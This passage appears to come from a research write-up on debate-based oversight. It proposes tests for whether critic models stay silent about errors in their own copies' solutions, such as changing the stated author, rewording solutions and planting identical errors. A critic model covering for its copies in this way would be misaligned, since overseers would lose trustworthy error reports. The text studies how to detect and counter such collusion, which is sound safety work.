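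To find out whether the critics are missing errors or withholding them to protect their copies, the evaluator can keep the solution the same and change the author named in the prompt. Suppose critic A names an error 70% of the time when the solution is attributed to another company's model, and 50% of the time when it is attributed to A's own copy. A blind spot cannot explain that difference, because the solution is identical. If the label makes no difference, a blind spot is more likely, but the critic might also recognise its copy's style. Having a third model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics would make the style harder to recognise.

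This check needs a second training run, but unlike the fresh-opponent test, it doesn't require training a new opponent against each frozen debater. It also measures something narrower, because critic B may have learned to leave out the same flaws as critic A. As with a fresh opponent, a model from another developer is the better choice, but it may still be too similar. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors, and in their own tests, models usually rated another model's reasoning as very similar to their own after reading it.

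The evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and miss some leniency, because critic A has practised on proposer A's errors throughout training and may have become especially good at spotting them. Planting the same errors in both sets of solutions can reduce this problem.

If the critics do spare their copies, the developer could add debates against the separately trained model to the training run. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' prisoner's dilemma, the larger models kept cooperating with each other, but their cooperation collapsed when they faced the one model that usually defected. Debating a separately trained model that exposes flaws might similarly stop the critics from staying silent, as long as that model is strong enough to find the flaws.
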